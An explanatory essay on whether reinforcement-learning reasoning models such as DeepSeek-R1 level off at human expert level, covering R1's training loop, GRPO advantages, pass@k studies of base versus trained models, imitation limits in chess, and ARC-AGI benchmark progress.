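# Whether reasoning models stop at human expert level, and what limits how fast search takes them further

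## The question and the ideas it rests on

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, by reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both did best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Their scores rose with more training, which led to the question of whether their ability would level off near that of the best human experts or surpass it.

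*Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, which Chris Barber posted on 26 January 2025, collects short answers from thirteen people in the field. Two of the answers appear under the heading "Is There a Ceiling?" Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, saw no reason for a plateau (a stretch in which more training or search brings little improvement) around world-expert level. He argued that reasoning models learn from tasks whose rewards a program can verify, and that nothing in this set-up imposes a limit near human ability. He gave DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Jacob Buckman, founder of the company Manifest AI and formerly of Google Brain, agreed that search can surpass humans, as chess programs did before deep learning. But he said search needs attempts that are easy to simulate and a clear condition for success, which most real domains lack. In those domains,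 he argued, the rate of search becomes the bottleneck, and a machine will not improve "faster per step of search than the expert".

Barber's main question was instead whether reasoning skill learned on some tasks carries over to others. Timbers expected superhuman performance on specific tasks with verifiable rewards. He saw no evidence of general transfer but found it extremely plausible. Buckman thought only experiment could settle the matter. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected superhuman results where an explicit verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, decides by a fixed rule whether an answer is right. Elsewhere he expected some improvement, though it might not be worth the cost. Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected only expert-level performance, and only where rich feedback exists. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, thought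 the important thing was how cheaply people could set up a verifier for each new domain, or a judge model (a model that scores answers where no fixed rule exists). These opinions are a few sentences each and cite no data, so they are more useful as statements of the positions than as evidence for them.

### How a reasoning model is made

Training begins with text that people wrote. In pretraining, engineers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. The data included a good deal of mathematics and code and, unintentionally, web pages with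 answers written by OpenAI's models. After pretraining, the network continues a text roughly as the sources of its training data would have. It can produce a plausible solution to a competition problem, but it is usually wrong.

Then comes the trial and error. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe it in detail, and the cleanest case is R1-Zero, a variant that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no human examples of reasoning in between. The loop ran as follows:

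1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each a chain of reasoning with a final answer.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the answer with a reference answer, and for code it runs the program against test cases. (A further reward went to attempts that kept to the required format.)
3. The update compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. It makes the tokens of above-average attempts a little more probable and those of below-average attempts a little less.
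4. The updated model goes on to new questions.

DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. This took roughly 198 hours on 512 processors, or about seven complete attempts per second. Over that time, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

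If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The starting model must therefore already be a decent guesser, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. DeepSeek's own results fit this. The training brought no meaningful gain on AIME for early models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but a separate run on a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of that model. So the quality of the first guesses probably matters more than the model's size.

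DeepSeek built R1, the main model, in several more stages, which added examples of readable reasoning and training for helpfulness. Its AIME score, 79.8%, was barely above R1-Zero's. Timbers offered R1 as evidence, but its scores alone only partly support his argument. R1 beat the average AIME contestant and 96.3% of the human participants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. People with PhD-level training and access to the web did better than R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 did not pass the best humans in any of these comparisons, so Timbers's case has to rest on how the reward works. Both sides of the later dispute appear in the conclusion by Guo and colleagues, who expect machines to surpass people wherever a verifier can evaluate the task but call tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge.

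### Policy, attempt and search in a maze

A maze is enough to define the remaining terms. In this maze, the path from the entrance forks left or right ten times, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next step, such as turning left or right at a fork in the maze. In a language model, the network is the policy and the next step is the next token. An attempt is one complete walk from the entrance to the exit or a dead end. Search means generating and comparing several possible steps or solutions before choosing one. A search step is one unit of search, such as trying one route in the maze, examining one position in chess, or running one experiment in a laboratory. A simulation is a substitute for the real thing, such as a plan of the maze in a computer's memory, where attempts use few resources.

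A policy that tosses a coin at each of the maze's ten forks finds the exit once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. A gardener who has seen many mazes and picks the right turn 80% of the time gets out in 0.8¹⁰ of her attempts, or about one in nine. Her gain per step, the average improvement that one search step brings, is far higher. But in a simulation that runs a thousand attempts per second, the coin-tosser gets out in about a second. If both have to walk, at five minutes an attempt, the gardener needs about three quarters of an hour and the coin-tosser about 85 hours. The coin-tosser's policy is the same in both cases, and only its rate of search, the number of search steps it completes per unit of time, has changed.

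Both walkers also need to recognize the exit when they reach it. If the task were instead to find the most pleasant walk through the maze, no fixed rule could determine which route was best, so a person or a judge model would have to rate each one.

### Searching while answering and searching during training

Search can happen at two times. One is while answering, as when a coin-tosser tries a thousand routes in one maze and reports the one that works. It then enters the next maze with the same policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the language-model version inference-time scaling, which means getting better performance from more computation during generation, through either longer chains of reasoning or several sampled responses.

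Within one chain, R1 checks steps, backs up and tries alternatives on its own. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Sampling several chains also helps. A single attempt by R1 on AIME is right 79.8% of the time, and a majority vote among attempts raises this to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts is right on 90.0% of the problems, so the vote sometimes misses a right answer that a verifier would have picked out. Sampling repeatedly from a weak policy helps much less. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, a vote among 64 attempts raised the AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

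Searching during training changes the policy. Suppose the coin-tosser practises on many mazes, and each success makes the turns that led to it more likely. If the mazes have anything in common, the policy learns it. Once it chooses the right turn 90% of the time, its success rate in a ten-turn maze rises from one in 1,024 to about one in three. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts were search of this kind, and the trained model uses their results without repeating them.

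Guo and colleagues trained their model by having it write whole attempts, scoring the answers and updating the model. They also tried a less crude method, Monte Carlo tree search, which is related to the search used in chess programs. It explores a branching set of partial solutions and uses a second network to estimate which branches look promising. This could help the model while it was answering, but they could not get it to improve the model round after round. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and when they capped the number of branches, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train.

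### Three claims in the dispute

Timbers and Buckman disagree less than the survey's layout suggests. Buckman accepts that search can surpass humans, and Timbers was talking about tasks with verifiable rewards. Three claims remain to be tested, and a person could accept any one and reject the others.

Timbers claims that a verifiable reward has no human ceiling, where a ceiling is a level that a method cannot pass however much computation it gets. Training on human examples plausibly does have one, because the target is what people wrote. Guo and colleagues gave this as a reason for leaving such examples out of R1-Zero. A verifier gives the same reward of 1 to a correct solution that any student could find and to one that nobody has found before. Other parts of the training could still impose a human ceiling, and R1 has two candidates. One is the base model, which learned from human writing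 and has to produce a right answer now and then. The other is the supply of questions. The roughly 26,000 mathematics questions were exam and competition problems with reference answers, and DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

Buckman's answer implies that search passes experts only where attempts can be simulated quickly and success is clear. One domain where search passed experts even though attempts were slow or success was a matter of judgement would refute this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes a similar distinction in an essay on reasoning models. A robot arm may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, while a model can write many proofs in parallel and a proof assistant can check them automatically. R1's results show the effect on a small scale. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which grew from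 the same base but lacked the reasoning training, R1 improved from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Tests defined success clearly enough on the software tasks, but Guo and colleagues say evaluation was too slow for them to run large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks. They expected to fix this in the next version, so the gap could as easily reflect unfinished engineering as a lasting limit.

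The remaining claim concerns everything outside those two conditions: there, a machine's improvement per step is no faster than the expert's. As a rough identity,

$$\text{speed of improvement} = \text{rate of search} \times \text{gain per step}$$

If Buckman is right, the last term can't exceed the expert's gain per step, and a machine can pull ahead only by completing more steps, for instance with more copies or longer hours. The expert's gain comes from a search function, which is the way the expert picks the next thing to try given the problem and what has been tried so far. The trained policy in the maze ended up with a better search function than the gardener's, 90% against 80% at each fork, but only after a great many quick attempts. It is much harder to say whether a machine can do the same when every attempt is a five-minute walk. Buckman gave no argument for his claim in the survey,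 and his wording doesn't make clear whether he meant a limit in principle or a fact about the systems of the time.

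## What would count as a plateau at expert level

Timbers's claim is about world-expert level, while Buckman refers only to "the expert". These levels of ability may differ, and a performance curve can flatten near either one for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

### Whose level, and with how much time

"Expert level" can mean the level of a typical professional, of the best individual, or of a team of experts with months to work. Whether a machine has passed it can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose a machine gets out of the maze on half of its first walks. It is well above the gardener, a typical professional, who gets out on 11% of hers, but below a champion who picks the right turn 95% of the time and gets out on 60%. With an hour, which is enough for twelve walks, the gardener gets out about 74% of the time, and ten gardeners with an hour each almost never all fail.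 The machine would also do better with an hour, failing about once in 4,000 mazes, so a comparison means little unless it states how much time each side had.

Machines reached human level on ImageNet in either 2012 or 2015, depending on which people they are compared with. The test allows five guesses at what each photograph shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), a neural network passed the untrained group in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another passed the trained annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, because hardly anyone practises.

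Timbers's phrase suggests a comparison with the best individual. Buckman compares improvement per step of search, so testing his claim requires giving each side the same number of steps, even if one side takes much longer to complete them.

### Four causes of a flat curve

| Cause | Why the curve flattens | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's level | The model imitates people and can at best match them | Train the same model on stronger or weaker teachers. The plateau should move with them |
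| The task's own maximum | No better result exists | Work out the best possible result independently, or switch to a harder version of the task. The curve should start to rise again |
| The grader's accuracy | The grader marks some right answers as wrong | Have a more accurate grader mark the same answers. The scores should change although the model hasn't |
| Shrinking returns | Each gain needs more computation than the last | Multiply the computation by ten or a hundred. There should still be some gain |

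Only the teacher's level ties a plateau directly to human ability. The grader's accuracy can do so indirectly, if people do the grading. The other two causes could produce a plateau at any level, so it would be a coincidence if they produced one at expert level.

English draughts has a known maximum. The program Chinook took the world title in 1994, after six draws with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers worked out a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) recounts. A program that plays this way can still get better at beating weak opponents, but against a perfect one it has nothing left to gain. (Perfect play on small boards in the game of Hex is a similar case.)

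The diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the retina, shows how the grading standard can limit a system's measured score. The reference diagnosis is usually the pooled opinion of a panel of specialists. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that, measured against this standard, individual specialists caught 82% of diseased eyes on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy ones, while a Google system in 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. If the panel were wrong about 3% of the photographs, a perfect system would score 97%, and a system could score higher only by reproducing some of the panel's mistakes.

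Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. This looks like a stall at expert level, but the cause could be the algorithms, the reference diagnoses or differences between these patients and those in the training data. Following the patients to see whose sight got worse would check the diagnoses without relying on a panel.

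The best example of shrinking returns is a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. It scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Spending a hundred times as much halved the errors, so the return was very poor, but the score had not plateaued.

### Imitation and its limit

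Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was any good. If 30% of players blunder in a certain chess position, the best predictor of their moves gives the blunder a probability of 30%. A larger network and more data make the model's imitation more exact, but an exact imitation of human play is only as good as human play. This is the argument for expecting imitation to stop at human level.

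Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of it. Take *k* experts, written *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, and suppose that a randomly chosen expert answers each question. With unlimited data, the model that best predicts the answers, $\hat{f}$, is simply the average of the experts. Its expected reward *R* is then the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

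An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one teacher is as good as the copy.

The objection, developed in the same paper, is that teachers make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position the teachers play the best move 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over six bad moves, at 10% each. A model that copies them faithfully also plays the best move 40% of the time, but if it always picks its most probable move, it plays the best one every time. The temperature setting controls this. At 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the teachers. The majority vote that helped R1 on AIME relies on the same effect, but the votes are the model's own attempts.

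They tested the idea on about a billion chess games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They made three training sets, limited to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a network of 50 million parameters on each to predict the next character of the game record. The models received no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. Each model then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels, rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

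At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. They did this only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. Most of the benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders in a small share of positions. In games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

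The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. They support this with their finding that moves varied less in the 1500 games than in the other two data sets. Three data sets are weak evidence, though, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur often. All three models also ended up near or below 1500, which might be the limit for a network of that size trained only on game records. Training a larger network on the 1500 games would help to separate the two explanations.

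The effect also fails where teachers share a mistake. If 60% of them make the same one, a low temperature raises the model's chance of making it from 60% to nearly 100%. A vote also can't select a move that none of the teachers would consider. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and their best models played far below expert level. So the argument about imitation needs a correction, but it probably still holds near the top of a field, where the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that everybody makes. The limit on imitation is a good vote among the teachers, which can be much better than any one of them. That limit applies to a model like R1 only through its base model.

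### Whether progress pauses at the human mark

If human ability were a natural barrier, progress would slow as machines approached it. AI Impacts, a project that collects historical data on AI, has dated the crossing for several tasks. Chess offers the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program at a rating of about 800 in 1957, a beginner's level. In 2006 the best program reached 2902, above the top human rating of the day, Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best stood at 3558. That is an average gain of 43 points a year before the crossing and 47 points a year after it. The 1957 figure is uncertain and long averages can hide short stalls, but there's no sign of a lasting pause. (Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, so even in chess the date depends on what counts as passing the best human.)

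The other games look similar. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and in October DeepMind announced a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Draughts programs took about 38 years to get from beginner to champion and another 13 to reach perfect play. For StarCraft, a video game, AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level. Buckman already grants that search can surpass people in games with a clear winner, as all of these are, so they provide little evidence about other domains. The retinopathy record is harder to interpret. Johnson gives about ten years for the step from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates in the same article, 1996 and 2016,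 are twenty years apart. Some other tasks have no record of progress through the human range because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers tested programs only against experts.

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, which can look like a plateau at human level. Suppose the error rate on a test halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and the human error rate is 5%. Accuracy rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, even though errors fall at a constant rate. Progress in image recognition seemed to slow near human level. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) described gains that flattened as systems approached or passed human accuracy, and AI Impacts found slower progress on ImageNet after 2015. But Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, describes the usual pattern for such tests as an error rate that falls exponentially and continues past the human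 rate. For tests of this kind, errors on a logarithmic scale are a better guide to progress than accuracy.

Reasoning models show no general slowdown either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of them. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five tries at submitting working code, showed no acceleration.

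### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a good place to look for a pause because its makers tested people on it, and AI systems have since gone from solving almost none of its puzzles to almost all of them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, in 90-minute sessions with a $5 bonus for each correct answer. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two tries.

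Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%. Chollet and colleagues report 62%, 66% or 75%, depending on which puzzles they include and how they count. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for 53% or lower on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. It also points out that a fixed session with a bonus for each answer encourages people to skip hard puzzles, so they would probably have done better with more time.

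| Date | System | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The first score comes from Chollet and colleagues, and the second from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. The LessWrong post reports the Gemini result, rounded to 85%. The last score comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists each model's best score at any setting.

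Scores rose fastest as they passed 60%, although percentages often move fastest in the middle of the scale. Progress slowed only slightly when measured by errors, which halved every three and a half months on average up to February 2026 and about every four months after that. The slowdown looks larger in percentage points, because the last ten points took about as long as the first 35. The systems come from different companies and used different amounts of computation, so the exact rates don't mean much.

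It is less clear how the 95% compares with expert performance. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores and their occupation or their experience with mathematics or programming, so there is no obvious group of experts to compare with. The best individual score is also unknown. On the older ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98% alone and 100% between them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of its puzzles could be solved by at least one of about ten people recruited at random online. ARC-AGI-2's official human score of 100% is also a panel's score, and the LessWrong post's author knows of no single person who has achieved it. Astra is therefore far above the typical tester, but may or may not be above the best one.

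The same author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, partly because some puzzles may have more than one defensible answer. If scores do stop near 95%, reading the wrong answers would help test that explanation. Wrong answers that follow a consistent rule would suggest a problem with the puzzles or the answer key. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) notes that when a test saturates, it is generally unknown whether the models improved or had seen the questions in training. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges that companies may have had limited exposure to the ranking puzzles when testing models on them.

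### Speed, reliability and discovery

Every puzzle used for ranking in ARC-AGI-2 had to be solved by two people before it was included. A machine with a perfect score would therefore have matched only what a panel of ordinary people had already done. Exams with an answer key, such as AIME, have the same limit because someone has to know the answers to write the key.

Such a test can still show a machine outdoing people in other ways. The machine may be more reliable, for example if a single system solves 95% of the puzzles and the average tester solves 60%. It may also be cheaper. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the puzzles at $1.90 each, less than the $5 bonus a tester earned for one correct answer. Or it may be more efficient. ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, consists of small games without instructions and counts the actions a player needs. In a run with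 an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between calls, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

A machine that does in an hour what takes a team months may well make discoveries, but the test won't measure them, because its score stops at what the panel could do. Measuring them requires problems that nobody has solved but that have a clear test of success. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where people have set a baseline but nobody thinks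 it is the best possible. These tasks leave room for a model to beat the best human result by a wide margin. If performance on several of them levelled off at the human baseline and stayed there after a hundredfold increase in computation, that would count strongly against Timbers.

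## Does a reward from a verifier have a human ceiling?

Written out in full, Timbers's argument in Barber's survey is roughly this:

1. The reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and not on whether it resembles what a person would write.
2. Training raises the expected reward.
3. On problems beyond expert level, some of the model's attempts succeed.
4. So training can take a model past the experts.

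The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim about correctness is close to the definition of a verifier, and training runs support the claim about rising reward, at least on problems like the ones in training. The claim that some attempts succeed is much less secure. A model can't learn from a solution it never produces, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning leads models to solutions they couldn't reach before.

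### Imitation and reward as formulas

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, reasoning included, to the question $x$. Imitation looks for the parameters that maximise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{human}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the answers $y$ are ones that people wrote. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, for which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula

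$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If 2% of experts get a problem right, $L$ is highest when the model also gets it right 2% of the time. But $J$ is highest when the model gets it right every time, regardless of how the experts did.

The two formulas also differ in where the answers come from. In $L$, a person can give the model a solution it would never have found. The model writes every answer in $J$ itself, so it can learn from a solution nobody has written before, but only if it happens to produce that solution.

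Some recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, with a weight $\beta$. For a single question, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. A starting chance of one in 1,000 becomes 96%, but a starting chance of one in 100 million only becomes 0.02%. So the penalty can create a ceiling, although it depends on the starting model's odds and not directly on human ability. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main training runs, so it can't explain what they found there.

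### When every attempt in a group fails

R1-Zero's training compared each attempt with the average of its group, a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the size and direction of the update for attempt $i$ depend on its advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so a rare success changes the policy a lot. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

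How often a group contains a success depends on $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $G$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

For $G = 16$ and $p = 0.1$, the chance that a group contains at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. For $p = 0.001$ it is about 1.6%, or one group in 63. If training returns to such a question ten times, the chance that any of the 160 attempts succeeds is still only about 15%. For $p$ equal to one in a million, about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

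These formulas don't include human performance. The model learns nothing from a problem that every expert finds easy if its own $p$ is close to zero, and it can learn usefully from a problem that no expert has solved if $p$ is 5%.

Also, $p$ can change during training. The coin-tosser in the ten-fork maze has a $p$ of one in 1,024, so only 1.6% of its groups contain a success. In a five-fork maze, $p$ is one in 32 and 40% of its groups contain one. Suppose it practises on short mazes until it picks the right turn 80% of the time. If the skill carries over to the ten-fork maze, 84% of its groups there will contain a success. Practice on easier problems can therefore raise $p$ on a harder one if the harder one is a longer combination of steps the model can learn separately. If the harder problem instead requires a single idea that the model almost never has, this practice may not help.

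### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a single problem this is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt is correct, and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large $k$ measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

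For mathematics, they compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematical questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

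Training can raise a model's average and lower its coverage, even on a set of two problems. Suppose the base model solves one with $p = 0.1$ and the other with $p = 0.01$, and that training changes these to 0.9 and 0. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 5.5% and the trained model 45%. With ten attempts, the averages are 37% and 50%. The base model moves ahead at 18 attempts and reaches 82% at 100. The trained model can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts, because it never solves the second problem.

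Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems, and held out 821 problems from the same collection for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
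| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The scores for one attempt support the premise that training raises the expected reward, though the gain on new problems was little more than half the gain on the training problems. Coverage fell slowly throughout, but the evidence that it fell is weaker than the evidence that it didn't grow. When the team compared six training algorithms, three ended level with the base model or slightly above it on the new problems at 256 attempts.

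The results on individual problems were similar. A trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its base model solved all of those plus four others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model could solve 19 of those. The base model also gave a high probability to the text of the trained model's answers, although the team checked this on only two problems.

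Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They attribute this to the number of ways a text can continue, which is so large that almost anything far from the base model's usual output is nonsense and earns no reward. Go programs could start from random moves and improve through self-play (games against themselves) because a player has far fewer moves to choose from. A Qwen model that learned by imitating R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$, so the limit is not in the network itself.

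If they are right, that is a problem for Timbers, but it doesn't put a ceiling at human level. The base model in the table solves 69% of the new problems with 256 attempts and 10% with one. Training that let it reliably solve the same 69% in one attempt would make it far better without adding any new solutions, and all six algorithms fell more than 40 points short of that. A base model can also produce an enormous range of answers, including combinations of methods that no one person would try. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited attempts even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so the limit is the number of attempts that is practical to run. Their benchmarks can't show whether solutions beyond expert level would appear within that number, because people had already solved the problems in them.

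### Lucky answers and longer training

A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and with many attempts this happens often. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such luck inflates the base models' scores. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. There were too many chains of reasoning to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each one several times and inspected some doubtful cases themselves.

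They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up as usual when only the answers were graded. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model could already solve most of their problems with correct reasoning. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

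Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model still overtook the trained one. They also read the successful attempts at the hardest of these problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. But these were 7-billion-parameter models and only a few problems, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The main weakness of the study by Wen and colleagues is the judge model, which may grade a base model's untidy reasoning more harshly than the fluent reasoning that training produces.

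Their programming results don't depend on a judge model, since a lucky guess almost never passes a set of program tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B was made by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had already imitated R1. It solved more problems than its starting model on most of six versions of a programming benchmark, and it kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse with other programming models, so the result seems to depend on the training recipe and the starting model.

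Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. If $\alpha > \beta$, sound chains are over-represented among the successes, so on average they get a positive advantage and faulty chains get a negative one. The proof assumes a group with both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems on which every attempt fails. The signal can also run out when nearly every attempt succeeds. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps. For the median question, about 30% of its correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning, which the reward could no longer correct.

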